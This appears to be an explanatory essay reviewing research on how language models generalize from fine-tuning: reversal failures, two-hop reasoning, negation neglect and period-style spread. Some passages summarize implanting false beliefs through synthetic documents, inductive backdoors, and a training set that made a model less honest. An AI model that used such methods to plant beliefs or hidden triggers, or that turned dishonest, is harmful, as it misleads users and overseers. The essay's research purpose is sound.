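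Suppose we train this model on "A, then B" with gradient steps of size 1. Each step raises *W*[A, B] and lowers the other three entries in row A. The probability of B after A rises from 25% to 48% after one step and to 92% after ten. The reverse question uses row B, which the training doesn't change, so the probability of A after B is still 25%, the same as for A′.

For the hidden fact, suppose the name f can stand for one of three functions that the model already knows: "double", "add 3" and "square". The model has one adjustable weight *u<sub>c</sub>* for each function *c*, and turns these weights into shares *q<sub>c</sub>* in the same way as before. To predict the output *y* for an input *x*, it takes a weighted average of what the three functions would predict:

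$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_c q_c\,p_c(y\mid x)$$

The true function is "double". One training example is f(3) = 6, which fits both "double" and "add 3". The other is f(2) = 4, which fits both "double" and "square". Neither example identifies the function alone. A gradient step of size 1 changes each weight by

$$\Delta u_c=\frac{q_c\,p_c(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}-q_c$$

The fraction is the share that *c* would have after updating on the example by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Each step therefore moves the weights towards the functions that fit. If the model computes all three functions without error, its shares change like this:

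| After | Double | Add 3 | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| f(3) = 6 | 38% | 38% | 23% |
| f(2) = 4 | 48% | 26% | 26% |
| Ten examples, five of each | 83% | 9% | 9% |

The weight for "double" rises at every step, while each of the others rises on one kind of example and falls on the other. The weights accumulate evidence across examples, so the model never has to compare two of them.

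The model uses the same three weights to answer "What does f do?" If pretraining has linked the idea of doubling to the words for it, the model now gives the right definition with a probability of 83%, although no training example contained a definition. The reverse question, which name stands for the doubling function, requires a link from doubling to "f". Training hasn't changed that link, so the model can only guess.

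### Two meanings of "useful"

The example leaves open why row B stays empty. One answer is that nothing in the text required it. Another is that the gradient of a step on "A, then B" is zero in that row, however valuable the reverse fact might be later. These answers amount to two versions of the usefulness account:

- The demand version is that training stores what would help to predict text of the kind the model trains on.
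- The gradient version is that training stores only what a step on the current example writes into the weights, and that a test question benefits only if it uses those weights too.

Branwen mostly argued for the demand version. Byrnes's argument, that models succeed because each training step strengthens a connection, is closer to the gradient version.

*The Reversal Curse* contains a good reply to the demand version. A reverse association would often be useful even where strict reversal is wrong, yet the models it tested showed no sign of one. If usefulness decided what training stores, they should have shown at least a small effect.

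Branwen's point about the extra wiring could rescue the demand version. A reverse association may be useful, but not enough to justify that wiring. One co-author agreed this was possible and said the experiment would still have revealed something interesting, namely that two-way relations are hard for these models to store. But nobody had measured the benefit or the wiring required. Without those measurements, the demand version can explain any result by assuming that the benefit justified the wiring whenever a model learns something and didn't whenever it fails to.

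Another defence is that training on ordinary text may reward storing reversals less than it seems to. When an article gives a fact in both orders, the two sentences are often close together. The model can then predict the second from the first, which it does well, without retrieving the fact from its weights. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why models also fail when their training text contains reversals in separate documents.

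### Latent learning

The two versions' predictions differ most clearly for experiments where the training text contains many reversals. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, trained small transformers from scratch on relations among 1,000 invented entities. The text included 20,000 facts in one direction, the reversals of 19,800 of them, and sequences that gave a fact and its reversal together. The models were tested on the 200 missing reversals.

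The training data stated 99% of the facts in both orders, which is about as much pressure to learn reversal as data can provide. The models had learned the forward facts and could reverse a fact given in the prompt, but their accuracy on the 200 missing reversals was close to zero.

A defender of the demand version could say that a model that has memorized both orders of a fact separately gains nothing more from a rule connecting them. That may be right, but the rule's usefulness then depends on everything else that training has already stored. Since that depends on how gradient steps build up the weights, the demand version becomes the gradient version.

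Lampinen and colleagues took the term "latent learning" from experiments with rats in the first half of the twentieth century. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed in a maze. When the experimenters put them back later, hungry or thirsty, they went quickly to the right place, so they had learned where the food and water were before that information was useful to them. The paper's central claim is that neural networks mostly fail to do this. The networks learn information only to the extent that it matters for the current task, and use it later only when the new task cues it directly or by association.

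In the paper's formal sketch, a training sequence consists of some information *x*, a task *t* and the correct answer *f*(*x*, *t*). For example, *x* could be "Plato taught Aristotle" and *t* the question of whom Plato taught. Let *t′* be another question that *x* is enough to answer, such as who taught Aristotle, and suppose the model has learned how to do *t′* from other examples. The paper claims that training on [*x*, *t*, *f*(*x*, *t*)] will not in general teach the model to answer *t′* when *x* is absent from the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues expect the model to answer both questions if "Plato taught Aristotle" is in the prompt. Without that sentence, they expect it to answer the forward question but usually not the reverse one.

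By September 2025, two years after the reversal curse, that was no longer a risky prediction. Their other tests are more informative because they don't involve word order. In one, the model learned 4,096 codebooks, each pairing 40 symbols with code symbols. Some training documents listed a codebook's pairs, and others used the codebook to encode a string. For some codebooks, the researchers left certain pairs out of all the encoding examples but kept them in the listings. The model could recite these pairs, and could use them if the listing was in the prompt. Without the listing, its accuracy at encoding strings with them was around chance.

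In another test, an agent was trained in mazes with 20 objects. In each maze, 15 of the objects served as goals during training, while the agent passed the other five but never had to find them. It was much worse at finding those five later, even in a version where it was also trained to reconstruct everything it saw. So the failure doesn't come from leaving the extra information out of the loss.

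Accuracy on the missing reversals and code pairs was high once the researchers put the relevant training document back into the prompt. They chose the document themselves, so this doesn't show that a model could find it. The method worked well only if some training documents had given the model practice at using one part of a text to complete another. Without that practice, accuracy was about 12% on reversals and 6% on codes.

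An important exception to this account came from a further dataset, built from real categories such as animals. Even ordinary models did fairly well on its reversals when there were strong associative cues. If every other bird in the text has wings, a model can guess that eagles do without having read it. Accuracy fell when the researchers chose wrong answers that shared these associations. In their 2026 follow-up, Chaudhry and colleagues therefore separated reversals that a model could also reach through another chain of facts from strict reversals, which had no such alternative route.

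Lampinen and colleagues use the same exception to explain earlier successes, suggesting that several steps of association may have been enough to produce the German answers for "Latent's AI assistant". They also note that accuracy in such studies is usually low, and that the boundary between their failures and these successes needs more study. They don't discuss City 50337. Arguably, the city's identity was relevant to the training task and its codename cues it in the test, but the model failed the codebook test even though that prompt also included the codebook's name.

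Byrnes's argument suggests a reason for the difference. GPT-3.5 already had a concept of Paris that it could use to answer all kinds of questions. A small model trained from scratch has no concept of codebook 1,207 to link the codebook's name to, so it has to learn the use of each pair separately. No experiment in the paper tests this explanation. One could test it by fine-tuning a large pretrained model on codebooks that follow a rule it already knows, such as shifting each letter by three, and comparing the results with those from random codebooks.

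### Accurate predictions with the wrong definition

Neither version explains well why models were so much better at the training task than at stating the rule. Evans replied to Byrnes that the explanation made sense, but that learning to predict the training examples did not automatically lead to correct answers about the rule behind them.

In the three-function example, the functions give 10, 8 and 25 for the new input 5, so the model predicts the right output with a probability of 83%. It gives the right definition with the same probability, because both answers depend on the same weights. If real models worked this way and had no trouble writing definitions, the two abilities would rise and fall together. A model that had settled on the wrong function would also predict that function's outputs.

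A reader asked about this under the forum announcement. Before checking, Johannes Treutlein, a lead author, guessed that accuracy on new inputs would correlate with accuracy on definitions, and that a model's predictions would not fit its own definition any better than they fit the true function. He found a correlation of about 0.16, which barely supported the first guess. The model that computed 1.75*x* correctly for most inputs but gave other definitions supported the second.

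The low correlation could be partly noise, since each data point was one model on one function, and some functions may be harder to write down than others regardless of what the model has learned. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning builds one connection and pretraining supplies everything after it.

The gradient version can allow for other ways to lower the loss. A step on f(3) = 6 changes every weight that would make 6 more likely, and some of those weights may link the name f and the input 3 directly to the output 6 without involving any concept of the function. These links lower the training loss but don't help the model define the function. This may be why Gemma 3 almost never identified the city unless fine-tuning was limited to a single layer.

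With this repair, the account also has to specify how much of the learning goes to a shared concept and how much to a set of direct links, if gradient descent can learn both. Neither Byrnes's comment nor the demand version specifies this.

### Right and wrong inferences from one bias

Mathematics can supply the missing part for very small models. In *Generalization or Hallucination*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked why fine-tuning on new facts sometimes leads models to correct conclusions and sometimes to false ones. They attribute both to the same tendency to associate things that occur together.

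In their experiments, the training text gave each invented person one fact, such as living in Paris. For a fifth of the people, it also gave a second fact, such as speaking French. The researchers then asked for the second fact about everyone else. In one dataset, the pairs matched the real world. In the others, the link was arbitrary, so that, for example, everyone in a given profession had the same favourite colour. They ranked the possible answers by the probability the model gave them, with 0 for the top answer, and averaged the rank of the answer that fitted the pattern:

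| Pairs in the training text | Best of five models | Worst of five models |
|---|---|---|
| City and its real language | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| City and a wrong language | 0.19 | 4.55 |
| Country and code | 0.15 | 3.63 |
| Profession and colour | 0.82 | 1.84 |
| Sport and music | 0.17 | 1.28 |

Each dataset had five second facts, so guessing among them would give an average rank of 2. The models almost always extended the real pattern and often extended the arbitrary ones, though some did no better than guessing on the wrong languages. The models could learn a pattern from as few as four people per group.

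Huang and colleagues call the arbitrary conclusions hallucinations. The word is slightly harsh, because if all four architects in a text like green, green is a sensible guess for the fifth. But the model cannot distinguish a coincidence in its training data from a real connection, and a user who asks about the fifth architect will get the guess as fact.

The theory compares two versions of a one-layer transformer. In both, the score of an answer *a* for a person *s* and a relation *r* is

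$$W(a,s)+W(a,r)$$

In one version, training adjusts the entries of the table *W* directly. In the other, *W* is the product of two matrices, and training adjusts those. If the matrices are large enough, both versions can represent the same tables. In an experiment with 80 people and 20 pairs of facts, both reached zero training loss, but only the version with two matrices correctly answered the questions about the missing second facts.

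The difference lies in which of the many perfect solutions gradient descent prefers. A two-by-two case is enough to see it. Let the columns stand for two people, Alice and Raul, and the rows for "lives in Paris" and "speaks French". The training text gives both facts about Alice but only the first about Raul, and *q* is the missing entry:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&q\end{pmatrix}$$

Training a single table favours the smallest sum of squared entries. Here that sum is 3 + *q*², so *q* stays at zero. Training two matrices favours the smallest nuclear norm, the measure that Ma and colleagues later used for their identity bridge. As in their example, the norm is smallest at *q* = 1, where both people have the same column, so the model predicts that Raul speaks French.

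In general, let *m*<sub>train</sub> be the number of people in each group whose second fact is in the text, and *m*<sub>test</sub> the number for whom it is missing. If training gives every known fact a margin of at least 1 over the wrong answers, then under the theorem's conditions the margin *h* for the missing facts satisfies

$$h\;\ge\;\min\left\{\sqrt{m_{\mathrm{train}}/m_{\mathrm{test}}},\;1\right\}$$

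With one known person for every three unknown ones, that is about 0.58. With a single table, the right second fact has no advantage over the other second facts. The proof for two matrices assumes that the model attends equally to the person and the relation. Huang and colleagues leave the case with learned attention to future work.

This counts against the demand version. Both models trained on the same text, reached the same loss and could have stored the same facts, so usefulness can't explain why only one stored the missing ones. The result also limits what we can conclude from the four-token table above and the 2024 proof, since both use a single table. A weight that stays at zero in a single table may not stay at zero in a network that builds the table from several matrices.

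The same bias explains the reversal failure. When the text contains only forward facts, the solution with the smallest nuclear norm leaves the reverse entries at zero, as Ma and colleagues showed. This one bias therefore accounts for failure on plain reversals, success where many examples share a structure, and false conclusions where the shared structure is a coincidence. No other account here covers as much with so little room for adjustment. But it is a theory of one-layer models, and it doesn't obviously explain the codebook results. A listing and an encoding are two relations about the same symbol, much like living in Paris and speaking French, so one might expect success there too. One difference is that Raul has his own column in the table, while each codebook entry belongs to a combination of a codebook and a symbol.

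### What each version rules out

None of these statements came before the results it was meant to explain, but some came before others:

| Statement | Date | Results already known | Results still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text rarely needs reversals | September 2023 | Reversal failure | Hidden facts, self-description |
| Fine-tuning links a name to an existing concept | 2024, after 21 June | Reversal failure, hidden facts | Self-description |
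| One bias yields right and wrong inferences (Huang and colleagues) | June 2025 | All three | Identity bridge |
| Networks learn what the current task needs (Lampinen and colleagues) | September 2025 | All three | Identity bridge |

Byrnes deserves some credit here, because his argument implies that models can describe their own trained habits. If fine-tuning can make any input activate a concept, then a model trained on risky choices should activate its concept of risk when someone asks it to describe itself, and answer accordingly. Betley and colleagues reported roughly that result in January 2025. But Byrnes didn't forecast it, since he was writing about functions and didn't mention habits.

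The demand version rules out very little in advance, because a forecaster would need to know how much each possible inference would lower the loss and how much capacity it would take to store. Without any allowance for storage, it predicts that a model will learn every association that would help it, and the reversal experiments contradict that.

The gradient version does rule out a model getting better at a question when the training steps, taken together, don't move the weights in a direction that helps with it. Researchers can check this before a test by comparing the gradients of the training examples with the gradient of the question. Grosse's group did essentially that for reversed sentences in August 2023 and got the right answer. The comparison would be harder for a hidden fact, because each distance contributes very little and the gradients change during training. Forecasters would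 also need the model's weights, so they couldn't use this method on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which produced most of the original results.

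## 2024 to 2026: new failures and successes that tested the accounts

Nanda's look-up argument and Branwen and Byrnes's version of the usefulness account explained results that were already known by mid-2024. Later results are a fairer test, because nobody could have fitted the arguments to them.

### Two facts from separate documents

Suppose a model learns from separate documents that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. The model then has to answer a two-hop question, "Where was Russ's spouse born?", without first writing "Hay".

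The look-up argument implies that the model should fail to combine the two facts. One unit detects "Russ" and makes the model write "Hay", and another detects "Hay" and makes it write "Showing". But the prompt doesn't contain "Hay", and the internal signal for writing a name differs from the signal that a unit detects. The look-up for Hay would also have to be in a later layer than the look-up for Russ, and nothing in training ensures that order. The demand version of the usefulness account also implies failure if no training text requires the combination, but it allows for success with facts that people often combine in writing.

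By 2024 this was a fairly safe prediction. BERT had scored 0.01% on composition in 2020, and the proof by Zhu and colleagues implied that a one-layer model would fail in the same way. The main evidence against it was that GPT-3 had sometimes answered in German as "Latent's AI assistant".

In November 2024 Mikita Balesni, a co-author of *The Reversal Curse*, and his colleagues reported a "two-hop curse". They have since revised the paper and given it a more cautious title, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), but the failure still stands. They fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, each worded in 30 ways. The models recalled the separate facts and usually combined them correctly when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, and the loss on the right answer was no lower than on a random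 one.

Balesni and colleagues then tried two repairs. One forced the model to store the facts in the right order of layers. The other added a term to the loss, for which one version was

$$L = L_{\mathrm{LM}} + c\,L_{\mathrm{aux}},\qquad L_{\mathrm{aux}} = -\cos(\mathbf e_{\mathrm{Hay}},\,\mathbf y)$$

Here *L*<sub>LM</sub> is the ordinary loss, *c* is a small constant, **e**<sub>Hay</sub> is the vector the model uses to read the name "Hay", and **y** is the model's activity as it processes the question about Russ. The extra term rewards the model for representing Hay internally in the same form it uses to read the name. The models learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, and neither repair helped them answer. So the wrong order of layers can't be the only obstacle.

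The revision reaches a different conclusion. It adds an experiment, based on a design that Feng and colleagues published in 2025, in which only one of the two facts is invented. For instance, Llama 3 8B learned that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, a fictional person, has Scala as her favourite programming language, and then had to give the release year of her favourite language. Across 17 such datasets, the model recalled the new facts more than 99% of the time and the old ones, such as Scala's release year, about 65% of the time. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, so it combined the facts in roughly 30% of the cases where it knew both.

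The model can't have memorized answers about a person who doesn't exist, so it must have combined the facts itself. Balesni and colleagues call this result surprising. Their explanation of the failure is close to Nanda's, but it doesn't account for the difference between Scala and Hay. In a comment under the forum announcement, also called *Lessons from studying two-hop latent reasoning*, an author said that they had no good explanation and had expected "a reversal-curse-like phenomenon".

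Models also had some success when both invented facts appeared in the same training document. This is weaker evidence, since the model could learn to associate Russ with Showing directly. A commenter pointed out that a model could also beat chance by picking any place from the right document, and an author agreed that they should have compared the results with that baseline.

### A fact stored twice

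One commenter in the forum discussion suggested that a model doesn't form a proper concept of Hay if it has seen the name in only two facts, whereas Scala is already a concept with many connections. This applies Byrnes's argument about City 50337 to a new case. Another commenter, who had studied two-hop questions with artificial data, reported that learning to answer them takes about twice as many weights as learning the separate facts. A model seems to need to learn a fact twice to use it in either position, as the look-up argument implies.

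Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found out where the second copy has to be. They trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style model from scratch on artificial facts. The model saw every fact on its own, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-hop training questions. The test questions were new combinations:

| First fact appeared in two-hop training questions | Second fact appeared in two-hop training questions | Result on new questions |
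|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect accuracy after long training |
| No | Yes | Partial improvement, later in training |
| Yes | No | Near chance |
| No | No | Near chance |

Success depended only on the second fact. To see why, Zhang and colleagues traced how the answer develops across layers. On two-hop questions, the model has identified the linking entity by layer 5, and the layers above must retrieve the second fact. When the model trains on that fact alone, the lower layers already find the answer, and the upper layers only pass it on. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by using a single matrix to predict the final layer's activity from layer 5. The prediction was nearly perfect for single facts and much worse for two-hop questions.

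They then replaced the representation of the linking entity with one taken from a different fact about the same entity. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. Later it didn't, and at about the same time the model began to answer new questions. The model had come to represent the entity the same way wherever it appeared. Wang and Sun had said in 2025 that transformers are bad at representing entities consistently, but consistency was not enough here because the upper layers still lacked the second fact.

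If the lower layers store a fact that the upper layers must also use, a model that uses the same weights for both should need only one copy. Zhang and colleagues trained a model whose top four layers shared their weights with the bottom four, and it succeeded on all four kinds of question. Further training the upper layers on single facts, presented as internal representations, also helped a lot.

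The table may explain Scala too. Pretraining text probably contains many passages where a model must identify Scala indirectly and then predict text about it, so Llama's upper layers may already store its release year. A new fact about Nadia would then only need to supply the first step. If this is right, models should mostly fail when the first fact comes from pretraining and the second is invented, but Balesni and colleagues did not test this.

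### Stronger models

Experiments with invented facts show what fine-tuning can do, but they are weak evidence of how well a commercial model combines facts from pretraining. Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* measured this at the turn of 2026 with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Greenblatt chose combinations that were unlikely to appear in any text, and a model that always gave the most common answer would have scored below 5%.

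| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance with four hops. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini depend on a prompt that counted from 1 to 300 after the question, which gave the models more positions at which to compute but no information. Without the counting, Gemini's scores were 46% and 18%, and Opus 4 scored 17% on two hops. Gemini's figures are less certain because users can't turn off its written reasoning. Greenblatt counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but he thinks there is a small chance that some reasoning stayed hidden.

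The improvement was on old facts, so it doesn't contradict the fine-tuning results, but it shows that the two-hop curse is not a fixed limit of language models. Neither the look-up argument nor the usefulness account predicted how performance would change with stronger models. Progress was also uneven, with Opus 4 doing better than the later Opus 4.5.

One AI researcher, Leo Gao, did make a forecast in January 2023, suggesting that models would keep struggling to combine facts without written reasoning. He set up a question on Manifold, a prediction market, about whether by 2026 a model would be able to add the atomic number of uranium to Euler's age at death. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got this right in all 128 attempts. A harder question asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini answered it correctly 80% of the time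 with the counting and 20% without, while Opus 4.5 never did. Greenblatt judges the forecast wrong on both questions.

The difference between the two questions still fits the look-up argument. Adding two numbers requires two independent look-ups, but to name the element, the model has to use the sum as the input to another look-up. On larger sets of similar questions, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% on sums and 7.3% on elements, while Gemini scored 89.0% and 36.0%. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 followed three-step chains perfectly, so the difficulty, as with reversal, is in retrieving facts from the weights.

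### Documents that say they are false

*Negation Neglect* (Mayne and colleagues, 2026) showed that when models are trained on text that presents a claim and says it is false, they come to treat the claim as true.

The look-up argument gives a reason to expect this. Training on "It is false that cakes bake at 450°F" strengthens an entry that makes the model write "450°F" after "cakes bake at", whatever came earlier in the sentence. The demand version of the usefulness account seems to imply the opposite. Training should store the negation, because it should help the model predict the rest of the document and other text on the subject.

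A defender could reply that the model doesn't need to store the warning because it can read it in the document, the same reply as for articles that give a fact in both orders. This defence would make the demand version compatible with the result, but also with the opposite one.

Earlier evidence came from a milder case. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied how firmly models hold false beliefs that researchers have trained into them. For each of 24 false claims, they generated 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the claim as true. They mixed these with the same number of ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture. The claims ranged from plausible ones, such as a golfer turning down a new league, to egregious ones, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

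The models generally applied the false claims well beyond the training text. A model trained on the wrong baking temperature used it when writing code for a smart oven. The models' belief fell only slightly when the prompt told them that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should go by common sense. Belief in egregious claims was easier to weaken. The model trained on an inverse cube law of gravity used it in physics problems but could identify it as an error when asked to criticize a text. When Slocum and colleagues labelled the training documents as false, this reduced belief in egregious claims but hardly affected belief in plausible ones.

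The gradient version of the usefulness account can produce this pattern, as a small example with invented numbers shows. Let *z* be the logarithm of the odds that the model gives the false answer instead of the true one:

$$z = b + u + v\,c$$

Here *b* is its value before training, and *c* is 1 if the text carries a label saying that it is false and 0 if it doesn't. Training can change *u*, which affects every text, and *v*, which matters only when the label is present. If every training document has the label, each gradient step changes *u* and *v* by the same amount. Suppose training stops when the model predicts the false answer in labelled text with 95% probability, or *z* = 3. Half of the total change has then gone into *u*, so an ordinary question without a label gets

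$$z = b + \frac{3-b}{2} = \frac{3+b}{2}$$

| Claim | Before training | Labelled text, after training | Ordinary question, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible (*b* = −1) | 27% | 95% | 73% |
| Egregious (*b* = −9) | 0.01% | 95% | 5% |

Without labels in training, both claims would reach 95% on ordinary questions. The label therefore lowers the egregious claim's score a lot and the plausible claim's much less. The training text never discusses the subject without the label, so nothing in it makes the model put the whole change into *v*.

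The example is an explanation after the fact, and a real model may find one kind of change easier than the other. But researchers could test it by adding unlabelled documents that give the true answer. The false answer would then have to depend on the label, and the neglect should shrink. Experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues are consistent with this. After training on questions whose answers contradicted definitions with an unreliable tag, their models relied less on such definitions.

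### Old bird names

In December 2025 Betley and colleagues published *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. In the paper's best-known experiment, they trained a model to give bird names from the nineteenth century. According to Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, the model then acted as if it were from the nineteenth century in general. Another of the paper's training sets uses city names, and Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, list a pro-Israel slant among the effects.

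The look-up argument gives no reason to expect any of this. An entry that maps a question about a bird to an old name would not make the model answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century. Byrnes's argument explains the results better. A pretrained model already has some concept of nineteenth-century writing, and activating it makes all the old names more likely at once. If training links that concept to every prompt, it will also affect answers to prompts that don't mention birds.

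But the model could lower the loss equally well by learning to use old names only for birds. The equation for labelled documents applies here too, with *c* equal to 1 when the prompt is about birds. Because every training prompt is about birds, nothing forces the model to confine the change to that subject, and part of the change should affect everything else. With both the bird names and the neglected warnings, the model fails to tie what it learns to a condition that was present throughout training.

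Slocum and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained models on false claims. The models brought up the claims in answer to unrelated questions until the researchers put a marker at the start of each invented document and mixed in ordinary web pages without it. This contrast trained the models to keep the claims out of unrelated answers.

*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) found a more uneven effect from period text. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model on historical astronomy that put the Earth at the centre of the universe. This roughly doubled both the share of continuations that explained things in a premodern way, from about 31% to 65%, and the share that put the Earth at the centre, from about 8% to between 14% and 16%. After fine-tuning, the old manner of explaining was far more common than the old doctrine. In an earlier phase with other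 models, explicitly Earth-centred continuations fell from 3.3% to 1.9% after fine-tuning, while the text grew more speculative and hedged.

This case is less striking than the bird names, because the training text itself discusses the heavens in a premodern way. It does show that a model can pick up the style of a period, such as the nineteenth century or the Middle Ages, without most of its beliefs. Byrnes's argument doesn't predict which parts of a period a model will pick up.

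Terry tested the idea on a case where the answer seemed obvious. He fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B on 99 examples that named a favourite sports team from the American South, and another on 98 examples that named teams from coastal states. He expected the Southern model to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal, and he chose nine questions about politics in advance.

The models changed, but not in that way. Their answers to most questions were similar to each other and different from the original model's. Both became more favourable to the right to bear arms, usually a conservative position, and to abortion, usually a liberal one. They also sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, whereas the original almost always gave 9.

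Terry suggests that the models may mainly have learned to state opinions, since the original model usually denied having any. If so, they generalized the feature that the two datasets shared. He also considers whether fine-tuning made the models less coherent. When he asked the coastal model to explain its support for abortion, one reply was "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". Either way, the concept of a Southern or coastal voter was available to the model and fitted the data, yet training didn't activate it in any recognizable form.

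Such effects also occur outside experiments built to produce them. Ye and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that a dataset meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills had made it less honest. They also built an automatic search that found 6,575 harmless-looking training sets with unexpected effects. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample of these sets predicted the effects only slightly better than chance.

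### Which account did best

The look-up argument did best on two-hop questions. It implied that models would fail to combine facts learned separately, and the idea that a model needs a second copy of a fact in its later layers led to a successful fix. The argument also fits the results on negation, but it does not explain why a model trained on bird names should behave as if it lived in another century.

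The gradient version of the usefulness account did better than the others across these cases. It allows for models failing to combine facts, since training on each fact alone need not change the weights that would combine them. It also gives a reason why models can learn a claim without the warning that it is false, and why training on old bird names changes their answers on other subjects. The demand version did worst because it implies that models should learn a negation that would help them predict text, unless its defenders add that the warning already in the document makes learning it unnecessary.

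The gradient version's lead is less impressive than it sounds, because its prediction is mostly that some of the change will spread. Nobody used it to predict that sports teams would affect opinions on abortion without making the model conservative, or that premodern explanations would spread further than an Earth-centred universe. To predict these results, a forecaster would need to know which of the model's existing concepts the training examples activate most strongly, and how much of the change will depend on the subject of the prompt.

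## What researchers wrote down before the results

Before Terry trained his models on data about sports teams, he predicted which way the training would shift the models' political leanings and chose the questions that would show the shift. Few other researchers who studied generalization left a record of similar predictions.

### Opposite forecasts for two models

Terry expected more liberal answers from the coastal model and more conservative ones from the Southern model. His nine questions covered gay marriage, abortion, gun rights, immigration, the immigration agency ICE, social welfare, climate change and the two main parties. Each model had to answer with a single number from 0 to 9, and Terry recorded the probabilities of its five most likely answers. The original model gave one number a probability above 95% on eight of the nine questions, so even a modest shift would have been easy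 to see.

Terry did not say how large a shift he expected, and his paper gives no date for the hypothesis. He probably did form it before seeing the results, since few people would invent a forecast just to report that it failed.

Terry's best design choice was to make opposite forecasts for the two models. Both models often rated their support for ICE at 0, where the original model answered 5, and both became more favourable to abortion and gun rights. If Terry had trained only the coastal model, its answers on ICE and abortion would have looked like a success. If he had trained only the Southern model, he could have cited its answers on gun rights and its occasional rejection of gay marriage as support for his forecast.

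### Forecasts in the September 2023 discussion

The online comments came after Berglund and colleagues released their paper, so they can't count as forecasts of the reversal failure. But several commenters predicted the results of further experiments.

The most popular prediction was that training on reversed text would remove the reversal curse. One commenter under the post by Berglund and colleagues asked why this wouldn't work, since a model can learn to predict earlier tokens as well as later ones. He thought he could recite the alphabet backwards if he had sung it that way as much in childhood. At least two other commenters and one of the paper's authors agreed. Someone later updated the discussion with two studies from 2024 in which reversed training helped, and concluded that the speculation was generally right.

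That verdict is a little generous. In the tests by Kitouni and colleagues, reversal worked only when it kept each name intact, which the commenters had not specified. One of them proposed reversing every document word by word, though he admitted that something so simple might not be enough. The forecast was also safe. One supporter pointed out that reversed text has much the same effect as adding "B is A" to the training data, which would obviously work.

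One of the paper's authors made the more informative forecast that models like BERT probably don't have the problem. Two studies from later in 2023, also listed in the update, found much less of the failure in models that, like BERT, use the words on both sides of a gap. However, 2020 experiments by Kassner and colleagues had already given good grounds for this forecast.

Two people made opposite forecasts about including the invented facts in pretraining. A commenter thought order would matter less, or not at all, if the facts were part of a very strong model's pretraining. One of the paper's authors expected that pretraining a model from scratch on the same facts would give similar results to fine-tuning.

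Most of the later evidence supports the author's view, including the results of Allen-Zhu and Li and GPT-4's trouble with *Pride and Prejudice*. Ai2's *Olmo and equivalent facts* describes further evidence from Olmo, a language model with fully public pretraining data. A team led by Yuan He at Oxford found that language models often prefer one order of a fact, such as "Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raúl Maradona", to the equivalent sentence with the names swapped. The preference depended on the pretraining data.

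The two had in mind an experiment in which a very strong model would see an invented fact in only one order during pretraining. None of these studies is quite that experiment, which few organizations outside the companies that train such models could run.

The same commenter predicted, less confidently, that fine-tuning a weaker model such as OpenAI's ada would give a different result. An author replied that the paper already included ada, which has 350 million weights. Ada had failed like the larger models, so the prediction was wrong. It still counts as a forecast because the commenter didn't know the result.

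Another commenter said he would probably have guessed that models could reverse facts. He predicted that their failure to do so came from a lack of detailed knowledge about things like chancellors and composers. The January 2026 experiments with invented families count against this prediction, because those models had learned enough about the relations and still failed when the order changed.

Nobody in the discussion tested the two opposite predictions of how people would answer the questions about celebrities and their parents. One commenter suggested asking one large group who Tom Cruise's mother is and another group who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, because anyone who hears both questions can work out the second answer from the first. Someone offered to try this on a small scale the next day but never posted a result.

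### What Evans and his colleagues expected

The researchers who ran the experiments left little record of what they expected. In his December 2023 talk, Evans did not say how large an effect of scale his group had expected, or what result they had expected from the reversal experiment. The transcript doesn't record his audience's guesses either.

Evans came closer to a forecast when he took questions after the talk. An audience member asked whether models fail to combine facts because they retrieve them too late, with too few layers left to use them. Evans agreed with the intuition. If a model retrieves the first fact only in the middle of the network, he said, it probably doesn't have enough layers left to retrieve several more. His group had run some experiments on this, but not enough to give a good answer.

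In 2026 Zhang and colleagues found that the position of facts in the network does matter. The problem was that the later layers lacked the second fact, not that there were too few later layers. Evans and the questioner were therefore right that position matters, but only partly right about why.

The record is somewhat better for hidden facts. In the 2024 interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Evans said that most of the results in *Connecting the Dots* had surprised him. He had informally asked alignment researchers beforehand whether they thought models could make this kind of inference, and for most of the results they said no.

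This is better evidence than surprise recalled afterwards, because the researchers answered before they knew the results. But Evans didn't say how many people he had asked or which results they had expected, and he said he would like harder evidence. The account is also his own, and his findings are more impressive if nobody expected them.

Evans also guessed that future models might not be much better than GPT-4 at these tasks. No later run of all five tasks on newer commercial models has been found, so the forecast remains unresolved.

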